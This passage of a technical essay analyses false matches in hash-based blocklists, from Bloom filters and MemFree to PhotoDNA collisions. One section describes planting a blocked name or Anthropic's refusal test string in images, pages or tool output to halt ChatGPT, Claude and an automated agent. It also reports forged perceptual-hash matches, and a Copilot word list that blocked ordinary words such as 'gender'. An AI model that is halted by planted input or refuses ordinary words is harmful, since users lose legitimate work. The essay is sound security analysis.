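bits, where *u* is the number of possible items. The memory needed per entry therefore keeps growing as the list and the range of possible inputs grow, even if the designer would accept quite a high error rate. This holds even if something immediately tells the filter which of its matches were false.

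A small filter can adapt if it can use a larger remote store. Bender and colleagues' broom filter keeps a short prefix of each entry's hash in local memory and more information in the remote store. Suppose an entry's hash begins 011011 and the filter keeps only 0110. An innocent item whose hash begins 011010 will match. When the mistake is discovered, the filter finds the entry responsible and lengthens its prefix to 011011, so the innocent item no longer matches. The filter consults the remote store only after a false positive, and its local memory stays close to the minimum for an ordinary filter.

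The broom filter lengthens prefixes to stop old false positives from recurring, while a secret key stops the attacker from finding new ones more often than chance allows. Bender and colleagues assume this second protection and point out that one-way functions can provide it against attackers with realistic computing power.

This design suits a database, where checking the full records reveals each false positive, but a blocklist that acts on the filter's answer alone has no such check. If the developer also keeps the full digests, it can check each match against them before blocking anything, and adaptivity then matters only for speed. A developer without the digests could keep a separate list of known false positives. Rebuilding the filter under a new key would give each old false positive only the ordinary chance of matching again, but the developer would first need to obtain the digests,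 since nobody can recover them from a Bloom filter's array.

### The bet-or-pass test

A construction can also pass Naor and Yogev's game even if it occasionally produces a filter that fails completely. Suppose one filter in a thousand matches everything and the rest work almost perfectly. An attacker who must always name an item wins only about one game in a thousand, so the construction passes at ε = 0.001. But the attacker needs only a handful of queries to tell whether a particular filter is broken.

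Naor and Oved, in *Bet-or-Pass*, allow the attacker to decline to answer. After the queries, the attacker either passes, for a profit of zero, or bets that a new item is a false positive. A correct bet earns 1/ε and a wrong one costs 1/(1 − ε). With ε at one in a thousand, that is a gain of 1,000 or a loss of just over 1. A random guess breaks even on average:

ε · (1/ε) − (1 − ε) · 1/(1 − ε) = 0.

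A filter fails if some efficient attacker can expect a profit noticeably above zero. The construction with occasional broken filters fails easily, because an attacker who bets only after seeing ten matches in a row earns about 1 per game on average.

Knowing when to bet would help a real attacker. Naor and Oved imagine a system of many web proxies, each with its own filter. An attacker who could recognise the vulnerable ones could save up a false positive for each and send them all at once, causing a burst of errors that could not be predicted from the average rate. Naor and Oved prove that any filter that passes their test also passes Naor and Yogev's, but not the reverse. They also describe a filter that passes their test, a keyed variant of the Cuckoo filter that stores the PRF's output for each entry in one of two tables.

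They left open whether an ordinary Bloom filter with a PRF would pass. Tirmazi (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Bloom Filters*, answers that it would not, even with truly random functions in place of the PRF. In the proof, the attacker queries random items and bets only if they all match. This is profitable when the filter is saturated, with a 1 in every position. Tirmazi concludes that the filter fails the test for any target error rate lower than its probability of saturation.

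The theorem holds under that condition, but the paper is wrong to claim that it covers practical filters. The argument for extending it reverses an inequality. With the usual number of hash functions, a filter at its planned size has received Nk = m ln 2 writes, or about 0.69 per position. The example filter has 7,000 writes for 10,100 positions, so it cannot be saturated. Tirmazi's attack therefore applies to filters that hold far more entries than planned, where a key would not help much anyway.

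That does not prove that a normally filled Bloom filter passes. Some keys produce slightly more overlap than others, and an attacker might learn to bet only when the filter is fuller than average. In the example, a typical variation moves the false-positive rate from about 0.78% to 0.81%. A strict definition could count that as a failure, but the increase would have little effect on users' uploads.

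### When the attacker has the filter

The proofs differ on whether the attacker can read the filter's contents. Naor and Yogev assume the attacker cannot, and *Deletions and Dishonesty* makes the same assumption because the interfaces to such filters typically hide their contents. Filić and colleagues' 2022 model lets the attacker see the filter's array. All of the proofs assume that the attacker does not have the key.

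To separate these assumptions, Tirmazi takes a keyed filter that resists Naor and Yogev's attacker and stores the key alongside the array. The filter still passes their test because that attacker can see neither the key nor the array. It fails immediately under the 2022 model, where the attacker reads the key and can then compute everything.

A blocklist on a user's own phone or computer has much the same problem. To check a file without contacting the company, the device must compute the keyed hash itself, so it must store the key. A determined owner can probably extract the key and go back to searching privately. The company could keep the key on its server and have the device send data there for each check, but that defeats the main purpose of putting the filter on the device. A secret key is therefore a good repair for a filter that stays on a server, but not for one that the company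 gives away.

### A classifier in front of the filter

AI developers often combine hash matching with a classifier. The closest equivalent in the literature on filters is the learned Bloom filter, in which a machine-learning model first estimates how likely an item is to be on the list. If the estimate reaches a threshold, the system reports a match immediately. Otherwise, it checks a smaller Bloom filter that holds the listed items the model would miss. This can save memory or reduce errors. The games company Roblox has used learned filters to cut the cost of some database work by 25%.

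A key in the Bloom filter does not protect this arrangement, because an item that fools the model never reaches the filter. In *Adversary Resilient Learned Bloom Filters*, Almashaqbeh, Bishop and Tirmazi (2024) describe earlier attacks in which small changes to one false positive produced others. They propose using the model's score only to choose which of two keyed filters checks a new item. The operator puts the list entries that the model scores highly in one filter and the rest in the other, and the system reports a match only if the chosen filter does.

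This requires memory for a second filter and a second key. The attacker's chance of naming a new false positive is then at most the error rate of the worse of the two filters, plus a negligible amount. The guarantee holds even if the attacker can study the model or poison its training data. It does not cover lists that change after the operator builds the filter, which Almashaqbeh and colleagues leave to future work. They also offer a version based on a keyed Cuckoo-style filter that passes the bet-or-pass test.

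An attacker can still push traffic towards the worse filter. Suppose the filter for high-scoring items has an error rate of 5%, the other has a rate of 0.1%, and the model gives high scores to 1% of ordinary unlisted items. The overall false-positive rate is then about 0.15%. If 10% of all queries come from an attacker who always obtains a high score, the rate becomes

0.10 × 5% + 0.90 × 0.15% ≈ 0.63%.

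Here the key keeps each filter from erring more often than it should, but the overall error rate still rises fourfold because the attacker changed the mix of queries. An operator who expects hostile traffic should give the two filters similar error rates, even though the model will then save less memory than intended.

The repair does not work for the classifiers that OpenAI and Anthropic run alongside their hash lists. In a learned Bloom filter, the model predicts whether an item is on the list, so a keyed filter can check the prediction. The developers use their classifiers to find abusive images that are *not* on any list, and requiring a hash match as well would exclude those images. A key can protect the hash check, but it cannot prevent the classifier from flagging a harmless image.

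## The case that exact-hash lists are barely exposed

An exact-hash blocklist that stores full modern digests gives an attacker very little opportunity. A forged match requires a second preimage, and nobody can find one for a current 256-bit hash function, whether or not the operator uses a secret key. This argument is much weaker for short digests and old hash functions, and it does not cover attacks that use strings already on the list.

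### How digest length changes the odds

If a list holds *N* different digests of *b* bits each, an unrelated input matches by chance with probability

p = N / 2^b.

The table gives this probability for a list of 1,170 entries and for one the size of the NCMEC list that Concentrix audited.

| Digest length | 1,170 entries | 538,922 entries |
|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 64 bits | 6.3 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
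| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10⁻³⁶ | 1.6 × 10⁻³³ |
| 256 bits | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷⁴ | 4.7 × 10⁻⁷² |

With 32-bit digests and the shorter list, about 3 random strings in 10 million match. Someone who can compute the hashes privately would need about 3.7 million attempts on average to find a match, which would take a laptop seconds. With 256-bit digests, a machine that tried a trillion strings every second would need about 3 × 10⁵⁴ years. A list with 460 times as many entries would make little difference, because a match would be only 460 times as likely.

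These figures assume that the hash function spreads its outputs evenly and that an attacker can do no better than guess. Attackers can do better against fast, non-cryptographic functions, so for those the table shows how often accidental matches occur but overstates the work an attack takes.

### Copilot's list of words

GitHub's Copilot came with a hashed list of 1,170 words, and it would not respond to input or produce output that contained any of them. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a computer scientist at New York University, recovered the words in 2021. According to NYU's *Banned*, they included offensive terms but also "Israel", "communist" and "liberal". His program for recovering them, *JtR cracker for Copilot slur list hash format* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2021), shows that the digests were 32 bits long and had no salt.

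Accidental matches would still have been rare. A million different unlisted strings, more than most programmers type, would have had about a 24% chance of producing even one match. Forging a match would have been easy, though, because roughly 49 of the 209 billion or so possible strings of eight lower-case letters share any given 32-bit digest.

Longer digests would have ruled out forged matches but would not have kept the words secret, because anyone can hash every word in a dictionary and see which digests are on the list. Hashing does hide a photograph, since nobody can list every possible photograph.

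Users' complaints were about words that Copilot had matched correctly, not about hash errors. In the discussion thread *Copilot stops working on gender related subjects*, developers reported that Copilot stopped working on files containing words such as "gender". One of them worked in the fashion industry, where age and gender are ordinary product categories. Dolan-Gavitt called the approach "really just a list of bad words" and thought some entries were there to spare the company embarrassment.

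### When an attacker makes both files

The hash functions MD5 and SHA-1 are no longer safe against collisions, meaning that researchers can make two different files with the same digest. They have to construct both files, though, so the technique does not work against an entry that is already listed. An attacker has to make a forbidden file and an innocent file that share a digest, then get the forbidden one listed. After that, the only innocent files that match are copies of the one the attacker made, so the attacker also has to get other people to use it.

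Citizen Lab's *We Chat, They Watch* (2020) shows the whole sequence working on WeChat, a live Chinese messaging service. WeChat kept an index of the MD5 hashes of politically sensitive files and blocked those files for accounts registered in China. When someone sent a file that was not in the index, WeChat analysed its content and added its hash if the content was sensitive. The researchers made 20 pairs of pictures, each with one sensitive and one harmless picture that shared an MD5 hash. They sent the sensitive pictures between accounts registered outside China. A minute later they sent the harmless ones to a group that included a China-registered account, and WeChat blocked all 20. In a control test they sent only the harmless pictures, and WeChat blocked none.

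WeChat's entries were also hard to withdraw. In a separate test, the researchers sent sensitive documents and immediately recalled the messages. An hour later, WeChat still blocked the documents in all ten attempts.

The experiment depended on WeChat automatically listing files within a minute, based on what users sent. Lists of CSAM grow more slowly, and people review the entries. But review would not expose a colliding pair, because the listed file really does belong on the list. The main protection for these lists is that an attacker would have to produce illegal material, circulate it and hope that a list maintainer picked up that exact file. That is a serious deterrent but a weaker guarantee than the numbers in the table.

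Replacing the hash function removes the problem, but an operator that has only the old digests, and not the files, cannot compute new ones. For SHA-1, there may be a partial remedy. Git, the version-control system that most programmers use, has for years run a variant of SHA-1 by default. The variant returns the ordinary digest for almost every input and a different one for inputs that exploit certain published weaknesses (newren, 2025, *A couple small clarifications*). A blocklist that used it could keep its old entries, and the innocent file in a colliding pair would no longer match them, though the forbidden one would probably stop matching too.

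### A filter over training text

A list of everything a language model should not repeat from its training data is large enough to need compression. In *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) built MemFree, a filter holding every run of ten tokens that occurred at least ten times in the Pile, which is about 800 gigabytes of text. Each time the model proposes a token, the software checks whether it would complete a listed run. If so, the software blocks it and the model takes its next choice. The user sees slightly different text and no error message.

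The designers sized the filter with the usual Bloom filter formulas, for an error rate of about 1% and seven hash functions. It took up 1.6 gigabytes, compared with 40.5 gigabytes for a filter that also held the rare runs. At about 9.6 bits per entry, the smaller filter can hold about 1.3 billion runs. Full 256-bit digests of the same runs would need about 43 gigabytes, so using a Bloom filter here saves enough space to be worthwhile.

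MemFree made an average of 42 checks for each 50-token passage. With an error rate of 1% per check, about a third of passages would contain at least one accidental match if the errors are independent. The consequences were mild, since most passages needed fewer than five changes, and Ippolito and colleagues observed no loss of usefulness.

Ippolito and colleagues also estimated a worst case by counting the share of reference answers in standard tests that a model could not reproduce exactly with MemFree on. The share was about 1% or less for three question-answering tests, but 86.8% for summaries of scientific preprints and 88.6% for summaries of US bills. They attribute the high figures to texts that were probably in the Pile.

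The filter's errors look like a better explanation for the preprint matches. Only 1.38% of the ten-token runs in those summaries matched, barely more than the 1% expected by accident. A summary of 200 tokens contains 191 such runs, so about 85% of summaries that long would have an accidental match even if none of their text were in the Pile. Cutting the error rate to 0.1% would take about 0.8 gigabytes more and would reduce the share of 50-token passages with an accidental match from a third to about 4%.

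Other side effects come from correct matches. In one Russian test, 42.9% of the ten-token runs matched, far too many to be filter errors. The model's vocabulary was built for English and splits words in other languages into many tokens, so ten tokens may cover only a few words. Long names cause similar trouble in English. *Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models* (2024) describes a model using MemFree that avoided copying "The 2008 Atlantic hurricane season" by writing "The 200 Atlantic hurricane season".

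Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement*, measured how MemFree affected a model's answers to questions about news articles. MemFree lowered the model's score for matching the correct answers from 27.7% to 25.8%, while their own system, BloomScrub, left it at 27.7%. BloomScrub stores runs of 25 characters in a Bloom filter and joins overlapping matches into longer quotations. It has a model rewrite any quotation that reaches a set length, and it can decline to answer if several rewrites fail.

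Joining the matches also makes accidental blocking very unlikely. A quotation of 50 characters contains 26 overlapping runs, and every one must match. Even with an error rate of 1% per run, the chance of 26 independent errors is 10⁻⁵². A filter that is quite inaccurate on single items can therefore still support a reliable decision if that decision requires many matches together. The calculation covers only accidental matches, since someone who could compute the hashes would not be choosing text at random.

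Researchers still use MemFree as a baseline. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) tested it with runs of three to ten tokens, but built the list from only the most relevant passage that a search retrieved. A list that short can be stored exactly in memory, without a Bloom filter and its false positives.

The deployed system closest to MemFree is Copilot's filter for public code, which is separate from its word list. It compares each suggestion and the surrounding code, about 150 characters, with an index of the public code on GitHub. When GitHub announced code referencing, it said that under 1% of suggestions match and that matches are far more common in empty or nearly empty files. Users can either block matching suggestions or allow them and see which repositories contain the code. A Bloom filter alone could not identify those repositories, because it does not record which entry caused a match. Showing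 the source also lets the programmer spot a wrong match.

### Planting a string that is on the list

An attacker who cannot forge a match can still stop an innocent person's work by using a real one. If a service stops whenever it finds a listed string, anyone who knows such a string can put it in a document or web page that somebody else will give to the service. This is not a false positive as defined here, because the match is correct.

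ChatGPT was open to this in late 2024. 404 Media's *Not Just David Mayer* reported that users got an error message and the chat ended whenever a prompt contained the name "David Mayer". Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) traced the behaviour to a hard-coded filter on the model's output. OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake, and removed the block. The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reported that several other names still ended chats after that fix, including those of an Australian mayor and two American law professors. The result would have been the same whether the filter stored the names as text or as hashes.

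Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer at Scale AI, showed how to turn the filter against another user. He put the name "David Mayer" in barely legible type in a picture of an equation. ChatGPT stopped when it read the picture, and a user who had not noticed the name would not have known why. Ars Technica pointed out that a website could use the same method to keep ChatGPT from processing its pages. The filter also caused problems without an attacker, since many people share the name. A teacher with a David Mayer in the class could not have used ChatGPT to sort the class list.

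Outsiders may even have been able to add names. The Australian mayor had threatened to sue over ChatGPT's false statements about a bribery case, and OpenAI settled in 2023 by agreeing to filter them out. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* suggests that another name was added after its owner, an Italian data protection expert, asked OpenAI to delete personal data. Techdirt concedes that this is speculation. If it is right, a legal request was enough to add a name, without any knowledge of hash functions.

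A later case involved a string that the developer itself had published. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* gave programmers a test string that made Claude refuse, so they could check how their software handled refusals. The string was too long and random to turn up by accident, as a person's name can, but anyone could copy it. Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, lists places where an attacker could plant it, including stored documents, shared chats and the output of software tools. Many applications resend the whole conversation with each new message, so one planted copy could block every later reply until someone removed it.

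Somebody put a refusal string on the Wikipedia talk page of an automated agent that regularly read the page. *The Refusal String Attack* (2026) recounts that the agent's session ended without an error message each time it fetched the page, and that finding the cause took twelve hours. Others used the string to protect their own pages. *Blocking Claude* describes embedding it in a website so that Claude would end any conversation in which it read the site, although Claude often read an older stored copy instead. According to Frichette, Anthropic had changed Claude by May 2026 so that the string no longer worked.

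Planting a match for a word list or a test string is easy and carries little risk. To plant a match for a CSAM list, the attacker would have to possess and send an illegal picture, so this attack would be rarer. It would also be far more harmful, because the victim's account could be banned and the victim reported to NCMEC.

### What a secret key adds

A key helps most where the entries are short enough to guess. Without the key, Dolan-Gavitt could not have tested dictionary words against Copilot's list. But the list came with the product, and an attacker could have extracted a key stored there too. Even if the key is kept on a server, users can submit words one at a time and see which ones the service blocks. People on social media and Reddit pieced together ChatGPT's list of blocked names in roughly this way.

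A key also helps with short digests, because the 3.7 million attempts needed for a false match on a 32-bit list of 1,170 entries would all have to go through the service. The key makes no practical difference to false matches on full 256-bit digests, since a private search was already hopeless.

If a developer applies a key to the MD5 digests that NCMEC supplies, two files with the same digest still get the same keyed value, so an innocent file that collides with a listed one still matches. To tell the two files apart, the developer would have to compute keyed hashes from the listed files themselves, which it does not have.

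A key does nothing against planted strings once the attacker knows an entry, because the planted string is a correct match. Keeping the entries secret delays the attack, but a string has to appear in readable form to work, so each use risks revealing it. Participants in a LessWrong discussion, *Where are the token level LLM kill switches*, met this problem when considering a stop string for material that AI systems should not read. One thought keeping such a string secret would be "difficult but possible". Another objected that criminals could put the same string in malware to stop an AI system from examining it, and saw no reliable way to restrict it to legitimate users.

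## The case that perceptual-hash lists are more exposed than Bloom filters

Researchers can now use a laptop to alter an innocent picture in minutes so that it matches a chosen perceptual hash. Unaltered pictures also match each other more often than expected from the length of the hashes. Bloom filters have similar problems, but their designers can lower the error rate by using a few more bits per entry, or check each match against the full digests. Neither remedy works for a perceptual-hash list, because its false matches come from its tolerance of small changes to a picture, which operators want.

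### The three main functions

PhotoDNA is the main function NCMEC uses to detect CSAM, according to Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* (2026). Microsoft developed it in 2009 with the researcher Hany Farid and has never published the algorithm. Steinebach (2024), in *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA*, pieced together an outline from public information. The software shrinks a picture to a small greyscale square, divides it into 36 overlapping blocks, and records four numbers for the changes in brightness within each block. The hash is therefore a list of 144 numbers between 0 and 255, or 1,152 bits. Researchers often measure the distance between two hashes *x* and *y* as

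d(x, y) = √((x₁ − y₁)² + … + (x₁₄₄ − y₁₄₄)²).

Microsoft has not disclosed which distance measure or match threshold it uses. Steinebach suggests a threshold between 150 and 175. At 150, two hashes still match if each of their 144 numbers differs by 12.5.

Facebook's *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019) announced the public release of PDQ's code. Two unrelated PDQ hashes differ in about 128 of their 256 bits, and the designers treat a difference of 30 or fewer as a confident match.

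Apple's NeuralHash uses a neural network to compute a 96-bit hash. In 2021, Apple planned to use it to compare photos on users' devices with a list of known CSAM before the photos went to iCloud. Apple dropped the plan after heavy criticism. NeuralHash is still on Apple devices, and the company has not explained what it does there.

### How tolerance makes room for false matches

An entry on an exact-hash list matches a single digest, while a PDQ entry with a threshold of 30 matches about 2¹³⁰ of the 2²⁵⁶ possible hashes. If the hashes of pictures were spread evenly over all possible values, two unrelated pictures would falsely match about once in 2¹²⁶ comparisons, which is too rare for any operator ever to see.

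But pictures don't spread evenly across the possible hash values. A perceptual hash mostly records a picture's broad layout, which many unrelated pictures share. *MONET* (2026) describes a collection of images for training AI image generators and reports using pHash, the function on which Facebook based PDQ, to find duplicates. pHash grouped unrelated pictures of horizontal stripes, and it put a bee, a bird, a motocross rider and a coffee mug together because each was a small object on a plain background. These hashes were only one bit apart, so a stricter threshold would hardly have helped.

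A perceptual hash also has to change gradually as a picture changes, which helps a forger. With a cryptographic hash, or a Bloom filter that uses one, a near miss looks like any other miss, so a failed attempt gives no hint about what to try next. Someone who can compute perceptual hashes privately can tell whether each change to a picture brings its hash closer to a listed one. The rarity of accidental matches is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to forge a match.

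### Matches that researchers have forged

In *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021) tested NeuralHash against a stand-in blocklist of 20,580 dog photographs. They altered 10,000 other pictures, and 90.81% of these then matched an entry exactly. Most of the altered pictures had patches of colour, sometimes conspicuous but often hard to notice.

Researchers have forged matches against PhotoDNA and PDQ, which at first looked harder to attack because neither is a neural network and the usual techniques for fooling neural networks did not apply directly. In *Squint Hard Enough* (2023), Prokos, Fendley and colleagues forged matches for 17 of 30 pairs of pictures with PhotoDNA and for all 30 with PDQ. Variants of their method raised the PhotoDNA success rate to as much as 90%. In *Atkscopes* (2025), Zhang, Sun and colleagues tried 50 pairs and succeeded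 every time against pHash, PDQ and PhotoDNA, and 92% to 98% of the time against NeuralHash.

The PDQ results are less alarming than they look, because both teams used very loose thresholds. They based their thresholds on the smallest distance between any two of the same 157 photographs. Those photographs make only 12,246 pairs, far too few to find a safe threshold for a large list. The teams' PDQ thresholds were 90 and 92, about three times the distance PDQ's designers recommend. Even if PDQ hashes were spread perfectly evenly, roughly one comparison in a million would match by chance at a threshold of 90. At that threshold, a list the size of the one Concentrix audited would flag roughly half of all pictures, so no operator could use it.

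The PhotoDNA thresholds are doubtful too. Both teams measured distance by adding up the differences between the 144 numbers, which gives larger values than the formula above. For the same 157 photographs, Prokos and colleagues found a smallest distance of 1,809, while *Atkscopes* reports 3,855. Neither paper explains the discrepancy, although the *Atkscopes* attack also worked at a threshold of 1,800.

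In *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function*, Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel (2026) produced second preimages for PhotoDNA whose hashes were identical to the target's, so they fall within any matching threshold. They report success rates at or close to 100%, in seconds or minutes on a personal laptop. They also found that the function is piecewise linear and differentiable, meaning that its output changes smoothly and predictably over small ranges. This removes much of the difficulty that earlier researchers had faced.

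Forging a PhotoDNA match has quickly become easier. The method in *Squint Hard Enough* took about four hours per picture on a graphics processor, and the one in *Atkscopes* took half an hour on an ordinary desktop processor. CyberInsider, a security news site, reports that Microsoft confirmed at least some of the 2026 attacks affect the version of PhotoDNA now in use. A forger still needs to know a listed hash, and organisations that hold CSAM hashes keep them confidential.

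### Unaltered faces that match

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel looked for false matches that nobody had set out to make. They used CelebA, a public collection of 202,599 photographs of celebrities. After setting aside 4,629 duplicates and near-duplicates, they had 197,970 distinct images. Comparing each image with every other one gives

197,970 × 197,969 / 2 ≈ 19.6 billion pairs.

At a PhotoDNA threshold of 150, one pair of visibly different faces matched, with a distance of 144. At a threshold of 175, 32 such pairs matched, and the first appeared after about 25,000 photographs.

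The paper converts these counts into an effective hash length. This is the length of an ideal hash, with evenly spread and independent bits, that would produce exact collisions equally often. It is very nearly

b = log₂(number of pairs / number of false matches).

That gives 34.2 bits at a threshold of 150 and 29.2 bits at 175. The 1,152-bit PhotoDNA hash therefore distinguishes faces about as well as a 30-bit exact digest would, which is close to the 32-bit digests that Copilot used for its list of banned words.

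A hash that tolerates changes inevitably loses some effective length. Even perfectly spread PDQ hashes would have an effective length of 126 bits, not 256, at a threshold of 30. PhotoDNA's fall from 1,152 bits to 34 is much larger, probably in part because its hashes are unevenly spread. When Steinebach computed PhotoDNA hashes for 160,000 everyday photographs, the 144 numbers that make up a hash averaged about 64, whereas an even spread would have averaged 127.5. The numbers for the middle of a picture also tended to be higher than those for its edges.

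NeuralHash also did badly on faces. Twelve groups of different faces had identical hashes within each group, which gives an effective length of 30.7 bits instead of 96. Evenly spread bits would each be a 1 in about half of all hashes, but for faces, 30 of the 96 bits were a 1 less than 35% or more than 65% of the time. Many of the bits also tend to change together, which is why the first collision took only about 70,000 photographs. If the bits had been independent, it should have taken about 12 trillion, even with this imbalance. With heavy blurring, there were 270 collisions and the effective length fell to 26 bits.

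Apple told the researchers that it had reproduced all their results, acknowledged the problems and was looking for solutions. The researchers describe their discussions with Microsoft as constructive and confirm that their PhotoDNA results are accurate for the version in use.

It is less clear how far the results apply to ordinary uploads. CelebA consists mostly of celebrities facing the camera, and more than 70% of them are white. Comparing such portraits only with each other is probably close to a worst case. In a separate collection of pictures without people, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found no false matches for either function. The faces produced only one match at a threshold of 150, which is too few to show a difference, but the 32 matches at 175 suggest that faces collide more often.

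The researchers chose faces partly because CSAM often contains them. They asked organisations with access to CSAM to help test real material, but had received no positive reply by the time they submitted the paper. The paper therefore doesn't show whether actual CSAM collides less often than CelebA portraits. Other subjects may also be a problem, as the bee and the coffee mug suggest. Scanned forms and screenshots, which people often give to chatbots, also share simple layouts, but neither study tested them.

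### One in 50 billion of what?

The European Commission told the European Parliament in 2023 that PhotoDNA's false-positive rate was at most 1 in 50 billion, "based on testing". Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel traced the estimate to Farid's 2019 testimony to the US Congress, in which he did not explain how it was derived. Microsoft, NCMEC and Farid had already made that rate one of their requirements for any technology of this kind in 2008, so it was a target before anyone presented it as a measurement. Steinebach mentions an even lower rate, below 1 in a trillion, which he attributes to an NCMEC study and treats with suspicion.

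Testing the claim requires knowing whether the 50 billion refers to comparisons between two pictures or to pictures checked against a whole list. The CelebA results look very different under the two readings. The last row of the table assumes a list as long as the one Concentrix audited and pictures that collide as often as CelebA faces.

| PhotoDNA on CelebA faces | Threshold 150 | Threshold 175 |
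|---|---|---|
| False matches | 1 | 32 |
| Rate per comparison | 1 in 19.6 billion | 1 in 612 million |
| Effective length | 34.2 bits | 29.2 bits |
| Rate per picture, with 538,922 entries | 1 in 36,000 | 1 in 1,100 |

When false matches are counted per comparison, the result at 150 hardly contradicts the claim. A true rate of 1 in 50 billion would give about a one-in-three chance of at least one false match among 19.6 billion pairs. The result at 175 does contradict the claim, because the researchers found 32 matches when the expected number would be 0.4.

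The claim fails at both thresholds when false matches are counted per picture. A rate of 1 in 36,000 is more than a million times higher than 1 in 50 billion. That estimate is very uncertain because it rests on a single match. The true rate could plausibly be as low as 1 in 1.4 million, but even that is about 35,000 times too high. To reach 1 in 50 billion per picture with a list this long, PhotoDNA would need a false-match rate of about 1 in 27 quadrillion per comparison, and a longer list would require an even lower rate.

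The 2008 requirement refers to misclassifying "an image", so the per-image reading seems the natural one. It is also the reading that matters to someone whose photograph is checked. Governments that rely on the figure should ask what threshold and list length it is based on.

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel instead define the false-positive rate as the share of images that falsely match at least one other image in the same collection. This rate is 0.001% at a threshold of 150 and 0.03% at 175. It grows with the collection because each added image is another possible match. They project that with 100 million images, it would reach 0.51% and 16.1% at those thresholds.

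Those projections apply to a blocklist of 100 million entries. For a list of half a million, the expected rates are about 0.003% and 0.09%. The paper compares its percentages with the 1-in-50-billion requirement and concludes that PhotoDNA misses it by many orders of magnitude. That conclusion is right for faces checked against a large list, but the largest percentages greatly overstate the rates a developer with a list like NCMEC's should expect.

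### Steinebach's more favourable results

PhotoDNA performed much better in Steinebach's experiments. He first tested 2,000 photographs of cheerleaders in similar poses and found no false matches at thresholds up to 200. At 225, 0.3% of the photographs had a false match. He then compared 600 randomly chosen pictures with a set of 160,000 everyday photographs. The closest pair, at a distance of 50, was a colour photograph and a black-and-white copy of it. The next closest, at 221, seemed to be two shots from the same series.

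The larger test made about 96 million comparisons, roughly 1/200 as many as the CelebA study. Even if everyday photographs collided as often as celebrity faces, Steinebach would have had only about a 15% chance of seeing a false match at a threshold of 175, and about 0.5% at 150. That he found none is therefore compatible with the later results. He also warned that his tests were very small compared with practical use, and that operators checking billions of pictures might need a lower threshold.

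A lower threshold misses more real copies, but the two studies found different miss rates. Steinebach found that PhotoDNA recognised about 99% of compressed or resized copies at thresholds between 150 and 175. Among the near-duplicates in CelebA, it missed about 24% at 150 and 18% at 175. Much of the difference probably comes from what each study counted as a copy. Steinebach made copies from the original files, whereas the near-duplicates in CelebA included pictures with different filters and pictures of people in very similar poses. Some of those may have been separate photographs, so the misses were not necessarily all errors.

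### Where a Bloom filter is easier to defend

PhotoDNA does not necessarily make more accidental errors than a Bloom filter. Its rate of 1 in 36,000 per picture is much lower than the 1 in 1,000 that many Bloom filter designers would accept. But a Bloom filter can reach 1 in 36,000 with about 22 bits per entry, and its designer can lower the rate further by adding bits. PhotoDNA already uses 1,152 bits per entry, and its operator controls the error rate mainly by adjusting the match threshold. Longer hashes might separate pictures better, but Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel regard this as an open problem and point out that a longer hash would also reveal more about the original picture.

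A forged perceptual match is also more useful to an attacker. Unlike a Bloom filter's false positive, a forged PhotoDNA match should work at every company that uses PhotoDNA and lists the same NCMEC entry. The forged picture would probably still match after a website had compressed or resized it, because PhotoDNA tolerates those changes. A file forged to match a Bloom filter of exact digests stops matching if a single byte changes. That would be a serious obstacle for someone trying to get a picture into other people's traffic, because many services process images along the way.

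Replacing a weak perceptual hash is also harder than rebuilding a Bloom filter from its digests. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report, warns that the owner of a perceptual-hash database may be unable to convert it to a different hash function, much as an operator with only MD5 digests cannot upgrade them. A developer that lost confidence in PhotoDNA would have to wait for NCMEC or a similar organisation to supply new hashes made with another function.

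## Whether a key can protect a hash that tolerates small changes

A secret key works well in a Bloom filter because the filter only has to recognise identical items. A perceptual-hash list also has to recognise similar ones, and an ordinary keyed hash gives similar items unrelated values. Researchers have tried to avoid this by using the key earlier, to choose which features of a picture to measure. Such hashes can tolerate small changes, but there is little evidence that the key would still protect them after repeated probing.

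### A key applied after the hash

Suppose two copies of a photograph have the perceptual hashes 10110100 and 10110110. They differ in one bit, so they match at any threshold of one bit or more. If the operator puts both hashes through a PRF, the results might be 01110010 and 11011000, which differ in four bits. Two unrelated eight-bit hashes also differ in about four bits, so the software can no longer tell a near copy from a different picture. Steinebach, Lutz and Liu (2020), in *Privacy and Robust Hashes*, make the same point about cryptographic hashes, which can show whether two inputs match exactly but not how similar they are.

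The key doesn't remove collisions either. If images of a bee and a coffee mug both have the hash 10110100, the PRF gives them the same output and they still match.

An operator could restore the tolerance by storing the PRF's output for every hash close to a listed one. That takes nine entries per picture for an eight-bit hash with a threshold of one, but about 2¹³⁰ for PDQ's 256-bit hash with a threshold of 30, which is more than any computer could store.

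Encrypting the perceptual hashes and decrypting them before each comparison would preserve the distances between hashes. It would also protect a stolen copy of the list if the thief did not get the key. But the comparison would be the same, so any forged picture that matched before would still match.

### A key that chooses the features

A keyed hash can still tolerate small changes if the key determines what the hash measures. Suppose the key selects positions 1, 3, 4 and 8 of the strings above. Both copies then hash to 1110, while a very different picture, 01001011, hashes to 0001. An outsider who doesn't know the positions can't compute the keyed hash, so they can't check privately whether a change to a picture brings it closer to a listed one.

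The idea of using a key with such a hash dates from about 2000, when Venkatesan, Koon and colleagues, in *Robust Image Hashing*, proposed an image version of the message authentication code, a keyed tag that shows whether a message has changed. Their software breaks a picture into components at different levels of detail and uses the key to divide each component into random rectangles. It calculates the average or variance of each rectangle and rounds the result to one of eight levels, with some randomness that also depends on the key. An error-correcting code then removes small differences, so that similar pictures get the same short hash.

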